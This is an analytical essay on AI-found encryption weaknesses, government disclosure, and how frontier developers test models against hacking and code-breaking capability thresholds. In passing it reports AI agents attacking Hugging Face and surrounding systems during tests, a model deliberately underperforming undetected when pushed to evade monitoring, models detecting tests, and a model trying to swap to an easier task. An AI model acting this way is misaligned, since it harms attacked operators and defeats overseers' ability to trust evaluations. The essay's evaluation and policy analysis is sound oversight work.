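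Soghoian objects to the secrecy. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them, and that they could lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they speak out. That leaves outsiders to piece together hints from people who may or may not have inside information. He wants the government to brief cryptographers, allow them to talk, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly.

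Because the NSA breaks foreign codes, it also has an obvious interest in weaknesses that others don't know about. Wang speculates that the NSA had known of a weakness in elliptic curves since at least 2015, when it dropped P-256, and that it issued a warning only once AI could rediscover the weakness. Kobeissi cites the same decision as a reason to doubt that the advisory revealed anything new. The decision fits both explanations, and Wang presents no direct evidence that the NSA could break these curves. As Soghoian says, only people with access to classified information know whether it could.

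Altman defends the joint handling, calling encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. VandeHei describes the cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking" and writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". His approval is hard to share without knowing which models the administration stopped and why.

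The outcome partly supports the defenders. The companies reported the weaknesses, and the government told the public to migrate rather than keeping quiet so that it could spy. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the proposed "first look" would make an intelligence agency the first to receive every later finding. Unless the rule also set a deadline for telling users, it would let an agency with an interest in both exploiting and fixing a weakness choose between them. The equities process at least gives other departments a vote on that choice.

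### Comparison with ordinary coordinated disclosure

In ordinary disclosure, the finder first tells whoever can fix the problem. Here that meant the standards body, the large operators, and the people who write encryption libraries. The laboratories went to the government, which was reasonable because no company could have coordinated a migration of this size. Cloudflare received a briefing before the public warning. Valsorda, whose library protects a great deal of software, apparently had only the advisory's wording to work from.

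The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep the method from library maintainers, but not to leave them out entirely. They could have prepared updates knowing only which algorithms to replace and by when.

The companies offered no public proof of the secret findings and named no outside reviewers for them, although Anthropic had arranged outside review of its lattice work. They had a reason not to publish a zero-knowledge proof, since they would have had to disclose exactly what the attack could do. They could have avoided that problem with almost no effort by publishing a hash commitment, and there is no obvious justification for not doing so.

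Outsiders have some indirect evidence that the weaknesses are real. Three US agencies and British officials accepted the discoveries as real. Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and will finish moving critical systems sooner. Companies rarely take on that much work for a weakness they don't believe in. However, this evidence doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

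There was no disclosure deadline either. A 30-day or 90-day window would have made little sense for a migration this slow. Anthropic's policy allows a separate timeline in such cases, but neither company has published one for these weaknesses. The existing dates are for other things, such as Chrome's change in March and the requirement that new equipment for US national security systems resist quantum computers from 1 January 2027.

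If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody else finds the attack, it has about a 67% chance of staying secret for the seven months from the warning to the end of June 2027, when the two laboratories expect to finish their own migration. It has about a 0.1% chance of staying secret for 10 years, while everyone else catches up. The companies and the government should therefore set a date, perhaps in mid-2027, to review whether to publish more. This would not commit them to releasing the method.

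The missing discovery dates make the government's conduct hard to judge. If the companies reported the weaknesses in November, officials warned the public within weeks. If they reported them in the summer, the NSA could have used them for months before the warning. Each company could publish the month it first told the government without revealing how its models work. Although keeping the method secret protects users, withholding that date mainly shields the companies and the government from criticism.

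Ordinary disclosure ends with publishing the flaw and its remedy together. Here the government published the remedy first, which was the right order for encryption that people still use, but its advice should also have named the affected algorithms. Officials may have worried that naming them would attract more people to the problem, as Google's announcement about its quantum circuits had done. But the NSA had already announced that a discovery existed, and its examples narrowed the search. A capable attacker could interpret those examples as easily as Valsorda did. Meanwhile, ordinary administrators had to choose between Valsorda's advice to use RSA as a stopgap and Prince's advice to assume that RSA was at risk too.

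## Testing a model against a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act. It might promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft, or to delay release until safeguards are ready. The developer sets the level before anyone knows the test results, because once it has an expensive model and a launch date, it has a strong incentive to find the results reassuring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements that twelve developers' policies share.

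In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### What three policies promise about hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

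OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. (A hardened system is one that has been strengthened against attack.) The second is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the general goal.

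Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means extra help, and Google measures the additional harm against what attackers could do without generative AI.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking at all.

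| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, with a rewrite under way by August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity threshold | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | None |
| Harm in view | Attacks on well-protected systems, by criminals or by the model itself | Severe harm by people who use the model to attack | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and runaway automated research |
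| What the threshold triggers | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Better protection of the weights, and a written safety argument before outside release | Nothing specific to hacking |

OpenAI's wording is easier to test because an evaluator can give the model a hardened browser and see whether it breaks in. Google's wording also depends on attackers, so an evaluator has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. But Google's wording could cover a model that helps thousands of mediocre criminals without finding a new flaw, which OpenAI's Critical level would miss.

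The two companies also differ on models they use only internally. Google requires measures against misuse before outside release but not for internal use, while OpenAI's Critical level covers both. The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for OpenAI's approach because the main model involved was an internal research prototype.

Google also does not recommend the highest levels of security for model weights. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but argues that automated defences and adaptation by society make those levels unnecessary. This depends on defenders adapting quickly, which is doubtful because patching is slow.

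Anthropic's omission is odd for a company whose models have found thousands of software flaws. The separate framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 does cover cyber offence. Its voluntary policy is also less demanding in this respect than the regulation it proposed in June 2026, which would require developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

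All three companies have revised their policies in 2026 or begun to:

- In February, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but this applies only to models that can largely automate AI research.
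- In April, Google added a lower set of warning levels for weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not for hacking.
- In August, OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in and the first alarming results from a model called Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, has separate risk tiers for cyber offence.

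### Tasks of rising realism

A test starts with a threat model, which describes who would attack what and how the model would help. Google works backwards from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines its threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to help cause that harm. The threat model determines which tasks belong in the test. If the worry is a criminal who attacks people running out-of-date software, tasks that involve exploiting published flaws are enough. Testing for OpenAI's Critical level requires tasks that involve unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

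Written questions are the easiest tasks to run, but they test only knowledge, and a model may be able to describe an attack it can't carry out. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Scores for OpenAI's models on one such exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Once models pass most of the exercises, evaluators need harder ones.

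In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute also builds simulated networks in which a model has to carry out many steps in sequence. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and only Mythos Preview had completed it before. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. These networks lack some of the defences that real companies have, so the results could overstate how well the models would do against a real company.

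Real software is the most convincing test. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, where a model writes exploits for known flaws, and it scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination, which happens when a model has seen the answers during training. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Researchers had published all 20 more recently, between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores:

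| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, working out what a compiled program does, first try | 88.0% | 55.9% |

Both models did far worse on the newer flaws. Contamination could explain this, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Because the 39% comes from only 20 flaws, Astra's success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because both models faced the same flaws.

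During the test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. This is better evidence of dangerous ability than any of the percentages, because there was no published answer for the model to reproduce. OpenAI is disclosing the flaws to the maintainers.

Experts then had Astra try to exploit a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an exploit that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

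### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Mythos Preview eventually succeeded on the seven-round version of AES, but Anthropic reports that in earlier runs on AES the model wouldn't engage with the problem and concluded that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas. It later tried to switch to an easier cipher, and the researcher had to tell it not to. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't improve on the published attacks.

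Developers sometimes leave out much simpler steps. In a review of its first year of testing, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or take the best of several answers. It judged the resulting risk to be low and began to track such gaps.

Google's framework requires testers to account for the tools and computing power that people will probably use with the model. It also warns that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than Google does in its tests. An attacker has months after release to improve a setup, while the testers may have had days.

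Testers also have to account for the model's refusals. OpenAI measured Astra's highest scores without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. That is the right way to test against a threshold, because an attacker might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. However, the scores don't measure what a typical customer can do with the model.

The tester must decide in advance what counts as success. Crashing a browser is much easier than taking it over, so for the newer V8 flaws, OpenAI measured how often the model could run code of its choice. For a long attack such as The Last Ones, it also makes sense to record how many steps the model completes. A model that regularly reaches step 30 of 32 is close to success, even if its completion rate is zero.

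### A test for code-breaking

Because working attacks on encryption are easy to check, a program can score them. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) has 191 tasks, each on a different encryption or related method. Nearly all of these methods are past candidates from four NIST competitions. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the others at universities in Switzerland and Israel.

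Each task works like this:

1. The model receives the source code and documentation of a method.
2. It looks for a weakness and writes an attack program.
3. The program plays a game against a controller that holds the secret key and answers only the questions a real attacker could ask, such as a request to encrypt a chosen message.
4. The controller runs the program again with new random values. The method counts as broken if the program wins.

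Forty-nine of the methods already had practical attacks in the research literature. Mythos 5 broke 42 of these 49, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, broke 32. The test also covered Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When models failed, they had usually found the right kind of attack but used up their budget before they could turn it into working code, so a larger budget would probably raise the scores. Mythos 5 scored well above the other models only when it had plenty of computing time.

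The models may have memorized some of these attacks, but Fluri and colleagues read the records of the successful attempts and found that many took a different route from the published one. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each recovered the full key of a method called SpoC with only two queries to the controller. The researchers don't know of any earlier report of that weakness, so the models probably discovered it themselves.

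The other 142 methods had no known practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. The researchers also made weaker versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds, and each model broke between 24 and 61 of those. These successes are harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose many of the reductions, and some reductions introduced extra weaknesses that the models exploited.

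Weakening a cipher slightly can also make it enormously easier to break. The best attack on five rounds of AES takes about 2<sup>16</sup> steps, which a laptop can do instantly. Six rounds take about 2<sup>40</sup>, and seven take about 2<sup>100</sup>, far more than anyone can run. Scores on weaker versions may therefore give little warning that a model is close to breaking the full cipher.

The benchmark has two large gaps as an early warning. It can't automatically check attacks that are too slow to run, which excludes Mythos's work on seven-round AES. It also doesn't cover the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda thinks prompted the NSA's December warning, because its public-key tasks all come from methods designed to resist quantum computers. Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold specific to code-breaking, so no score on the benchmark would by itself commit a laboratory to act.

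### What a negative result proves

A working exploit proves that the model can write one, but a failed attempt may only have been unlucky. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of success on every try and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

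(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.94<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once.

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But a developer who wants to say that the model is safe has to rule out the higher rates, and that takes many tests. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 5,840 tests without a success, or about 58 for each of the attacker's tries. If each try cost $100,000, as Mythos's attack on AES did, the tests would cost about $584 million. The attacker's 100 tries would cost $10 million, which many governments could afford.

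Real tests are much smaller than this. GPT-5.5 failed at Cooling Tower, but if it had ten tries, as it did at The Last Ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Positive results are imprecise too, since 2 successes in ten tries are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 56%.

The same limit applies to tests of what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks from ExploitGym to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but if OpenAI ran 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a company running thousands of agents would see such attacks regularly.

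Tries are rarely independent. If every task on SRE-Bench were equally hard, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try, would solve 96% within four independent tries. It solved only 68.7%, so it kept failing many of the same tasks. An attacker with a single target may therefore gain much less from repeating a failed approach than the formula predicts. A tester also learns little about one task from 50 failures on another.

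Failed runs are also poor evidence about a different setup. If Anthropic had run its first AES prompt 100 times and failed each time, the formula would have put the success rate below 3%. That limit would have been correct for that prompt, but it would no longer have applied once the researcher sent a single message.

The formula also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI didn't report that Astra does this unprompted. The finding casts doubt only on negative results, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

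### Safety margins and early warnings

Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, so developers try to respond before it reaches the capability threshold. Google sets a lower "alert threshold". When a model's results cross it, experts assess how close the model is to the capability threshold, and the company draws up a response. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety buffer that must be wide enough to cover any progress before the next full assessment.

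The buffer can fail when models improve quickly. Suppose OpenAI had treated 40% on its capture-the-flag exercise as an alert and 70% as the threshold, and had tested every six months. Its models went from 27% to 76% in about three months, so they could have passed both levels between tests. Google's framework allows for this by letting Google test more often or lower the alert. It also lets Google raise the alert if experts decide that the model is still far from dangerous. Raising the alert avoids needless alarms, but a company in a hurry would also want to raise it.

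Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin, measured in the effective computing power used to train a model. The company dropped it in 2024 because it couldn't predict confidently how much more capable a model would become with six times the computing power. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

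OpenAI's approach lets it strengthen safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has reached a threshold. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of results from Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical. The drawback, which now seems acceptable for hacking, is that developers can rarely rule out a capability, so following this approach strictly would mean treating almost every strong model as dangerous.

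### Who reviews the result and who decides

Outside reviewers can catch weak elicitation or an interpretation of the scores that suits the company. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for them. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company, they see an almost complete version of its risk report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic requires a full review only if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A dangerous result on hacking doesn't make one compulsory, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review for any reason. Google's framework leaves outside involvement to the company's discretion.

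The final decision always rests with the developer:

- At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. Senior management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.
- At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.
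- At Google, the "appropriate governance function" decides, and the framework doesn't say who that is. A commentary on the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls its governance section thin.

None of the three policies lets an outsider overrule a decision. An employee who thinks managers have ignored a result can object internally, and Anthropic promises to show the full risk report to at least 200 staff. These measures make a bad result harder to hide, but they don't give staff a vote on the decision.

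OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February, and Astra is the first it has classed as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later after deciding that its new safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's policy gives its own models no comparable rating, so customers and regulators can't use the label to judge whether Claude is more or less dangerous than Astra.

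The published evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold. The policy refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. The policy also requires the model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which could still involve some human help. OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published, and it was right to call the model dangerous without waiting for it to break more systems. But a company with this much freedom to interpret "many" could also use it to keep a model below the threshold.

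## Why thresholds are hard to define for general-purpose models

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. More precise wording could settle how many, but other difficulties would remain. In February 2026, after more than two years of working with thresholds, Anthropic wrote that levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

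Thresholds are hard to define partly because the models are general-purpose. The same model proves theorems, writes software and breaks into networks, and its developer can't choose exactly how good it will be at each.

### How hard somebody tries

Claude Mythos Preview at first dismissed the AES task as impossible. The work then went like this:

1. After a researcher urged it on, Claude found some new ideas for attacking six rounds of the cipher.
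2. The researcher asked why it didn't try seven rounds, since the point was to beat existing approaches.
3. Over the next three days, Claude produced several hundred million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The researcher sent only three more messages of substance. They told it to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, not to switch to another cipher, and to keep looking for difficult results.
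4. Three days later, Claude found the key idea, the Möbius Bridge.
5. It refined the attack for a few more days. By the end it had written about a billion tokens.

The researcher's messages contained no cryptography. The researcher supplied a target, a working setup and persistence, all of which a patient attacker could also supply. The model's first answer was only a prediction of what it could achieve, so a threshold should count the final result as the model's capability.

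That result cost about $100,000, which a criminal gang could afford but a teenager could not. A threshold should therefore specify a budget. Otherwise one honest tester could spend $1,000 and report that the model can't do something, while another spends $100,000 and reports that it can. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't specify a budget. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a cost limit for one ability. Models cross its threshold for AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

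A threshold that names a budget can soon go out of date. Anthropic's early policy gave 1% of computing power as a figure for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because specific methods can become outdated. Prices also fall. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, an attack that cost $100,000 when the model was released will cost $10,000. If the threshold is an attack costing less than $20,000, the model will have crossed it with no change to its weights.

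Testers could deal with this by reporting results at several budgets, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and updating them when prices change. This would also make comparisons between models fairer. On CryptanalysisBench, Mythos 5 scored well above the other models only when it had plenty of computing time, so a test with a small budget would have hidden most of its lead.

### Skills that nobody listed

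Mythos attacked methods that have little mathematics in common, including HAWK, which depends on lattices, and AES, which repeatedly scrambles blocks of data. It also found a practical way to recover the key from a version of Serpent, another cipher, that uses 6 of the full 32 rounds, and made small improvements to attacks on several other methods, including SHA-1. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

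Anthropic connects this change to general progress in mathematics. Earlier that month, it announced that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The company doesn't say how much code-breaking Mythos's training included, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

If a developer who only wants to improve a model's mathematics could also make it better at breaking codes, no list of security tasks can mark where the danger begins. Few people would put an algebra problem on such a list. A cautious list would also have to include problems with ordinary uses. OpenAI's reported instruction to its staff in November, for example, included Boolean satisfiability, which engineers also use to check chip designs.

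Testers can measure a skill directly, whatever its source, as CryptanalysisBench does for code-breaking. But they have to think of the test first, and none of the three companies' policies has a threshold for code-breaking. Nobody was using HAWK or seven-round AES, but the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government in 2026 affect encryption already in use. General scores could serve as a warning. If a new model is suddenly much better at mathematics, its developer should test it for code-breaking, whether or not the policy mentions it.

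### The same skill in attack and defence

A ban on the ability to find flaws would also deny it to defenders. NIST invites people to attack candidate standards, and the attack on HAWK showed that its keys were weaker than expected before anyone depended on them. A similar attack on a scheme already in use could have been disastrous. In software, a maintainer needs a reproducer, a program that triggers a flaw, to confirm that the flaw exists, and an attacker can often turn the same program into an exploit. Madhavapeddy ran into a restriction on finding flaws when Claude Fable's safeguards blocked a maintainer's attempt to examine a library.

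Crossing a threshold can trigger conditions on who may use a capability and against which systems, instead of a ban. Defenders can then keep using it, but the developer has to check users as well as test the model.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for an evidence-based debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. A ban could make sense for an ability that defenders hardly need, but it would be a mistake for finding software flaws, because defenders who obeyed the law would lose the ability while attackers with an unrestricted model kept it.

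### Uplift compared with what?

Policies often define danger as uplift, and how much uplift a model gives depends on what the attacker already has.

Suppose that a gang without AI can break into 2 of every 100 companies it targets. With an existing public model it can break into 10, and with a new model it could break into 13. The new model's developer has promised to act if its model adds 5 or more break-ins per 100. The new model meets that threshold if the comparison is with no AI, because it adds 11, but not if the comparison is with what the gang can already use, because it adds only 3. If the developer had released its model before the other one, it would have met the threshold on either measure.

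Small increases from one model to the next make this problem worse. Five successive models could each enable 4 more break-ins than the one before, adding 20 in total without any single model crossing the threshold.

A developer can avoid this by using a fixed baseline. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes an attacker who has only "the best AI models as of 2023".

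A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against each year, because people recruited for a control group will have used newer models and learned from them. Eventually almost every model will exceed the threshold, including models that anyone can download, and a developer could truthfully argue that withholding its own would change little. Developers should therefore publish comparisons with both a fixed baseline, to show how dangerous AI has become, and a current one, to show how much a particular release adds.

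### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic has tried to make its AI-research threshold unusually exact. A model can cross it by replacing the company's researchers or by helping to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

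Anthropic had to clarify even this wording in April 2026, after readers questioned it. In July the company decided that a steady pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The same amount of help from AI could therefore cross the threshold or not, depending on whether something else was slowing researchers down. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

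METR then tried to measure the pace. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and worked out what one leading indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report implied.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
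|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private report | 1.97 times |

METR's main estimate is just below the threshold of 2, and its margin of error covers both sides, so people who looked at the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that it seemed plausible that the company did exceed that factor overall, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed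 the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

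The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it did not notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic could partly solve this by publishing a hash commitment to its forecast now and revealing the forecast later, so that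 outsiders could check its accuracy.

A company can use this kind of freedom to be more lenient or more cautious than its threshold requires. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, predicts that a company will change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act on an obviously risky model that hasn't technically crossed it. The commentary argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

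Companies could limit their discretion by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. If Anthropic had promised to act whenever it couldn't rule out a factor of 2, it would have had to act in August, based on its private report. Such a promise would also lead to some false alarms.

Governments can also blur a threshold by redefining the term that marks it. The US executive order of 29 September 2026 gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition as artificial intelligence. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the term can then no longer mark a level at which closer checks should begin.

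### Tests that stop working

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

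Tests of AI research have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

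Testers can measure hacking ability on real software, where a model can't reach a maximum score as long as some programs still resist attack. These tests are slow and expensive, and each success leaves the testers with an unpatched flaw to report.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model could then do badly on purpose, as OpenAI found Astra could when researchers pushed it, or behave better than it normally would. This undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. Testers can reward or train a model to try its hardest at a task, but they can't easily distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it suspects a test. They can compare the results with records of ordinary use, but these records rarely include the situations that worry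 them most.

### Other triggers for safeguards

A government or company could wait for real-world harm instead of measuring dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 requires most of its incident reports only after harm has occurred. Waiting for harm avoids the need to estimate uplift, but safeguards are then added after the damage, and victims may not know which model the attacker used. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI made the connection. Near misses would give an earlier warning if companies reported them reliably.

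Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the EU AI Act relies on it, but it is becoming a poor guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, often far fewer (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so it could miss many of these models. A lower figure would catch more of them, along with many harmless ones. Training compute also leaves out the computation users run later, such as the billion tokens used in the AES attack.

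On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Laboratories would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Loss doesn't depend on anyone's skill at prompting, and a laboratory can measure it long before release. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki, reports Anthropic's loss figures. They include three unreleased models, one of which is significantly more capable than anything the company has released, according to 机器之心.

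But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could become much better at hacking with no change in its pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a threshold. Laboratories would also need to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

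Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, instead of limiting the models themselves. This requires deciding which work counts. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but Westover and Sheffield want to leave room for safety research. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave a loophole. Their cap might slow progress in general, but it wouldn't show when a particular model had become dangerous.

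Anthropic has moved towards written safety cases, in which a developer uses evidence to argue that its model won't cause a catastrophe. This suits a general-purpose model because the developer can consider the model's safeguards and users as well as its test scores. But companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

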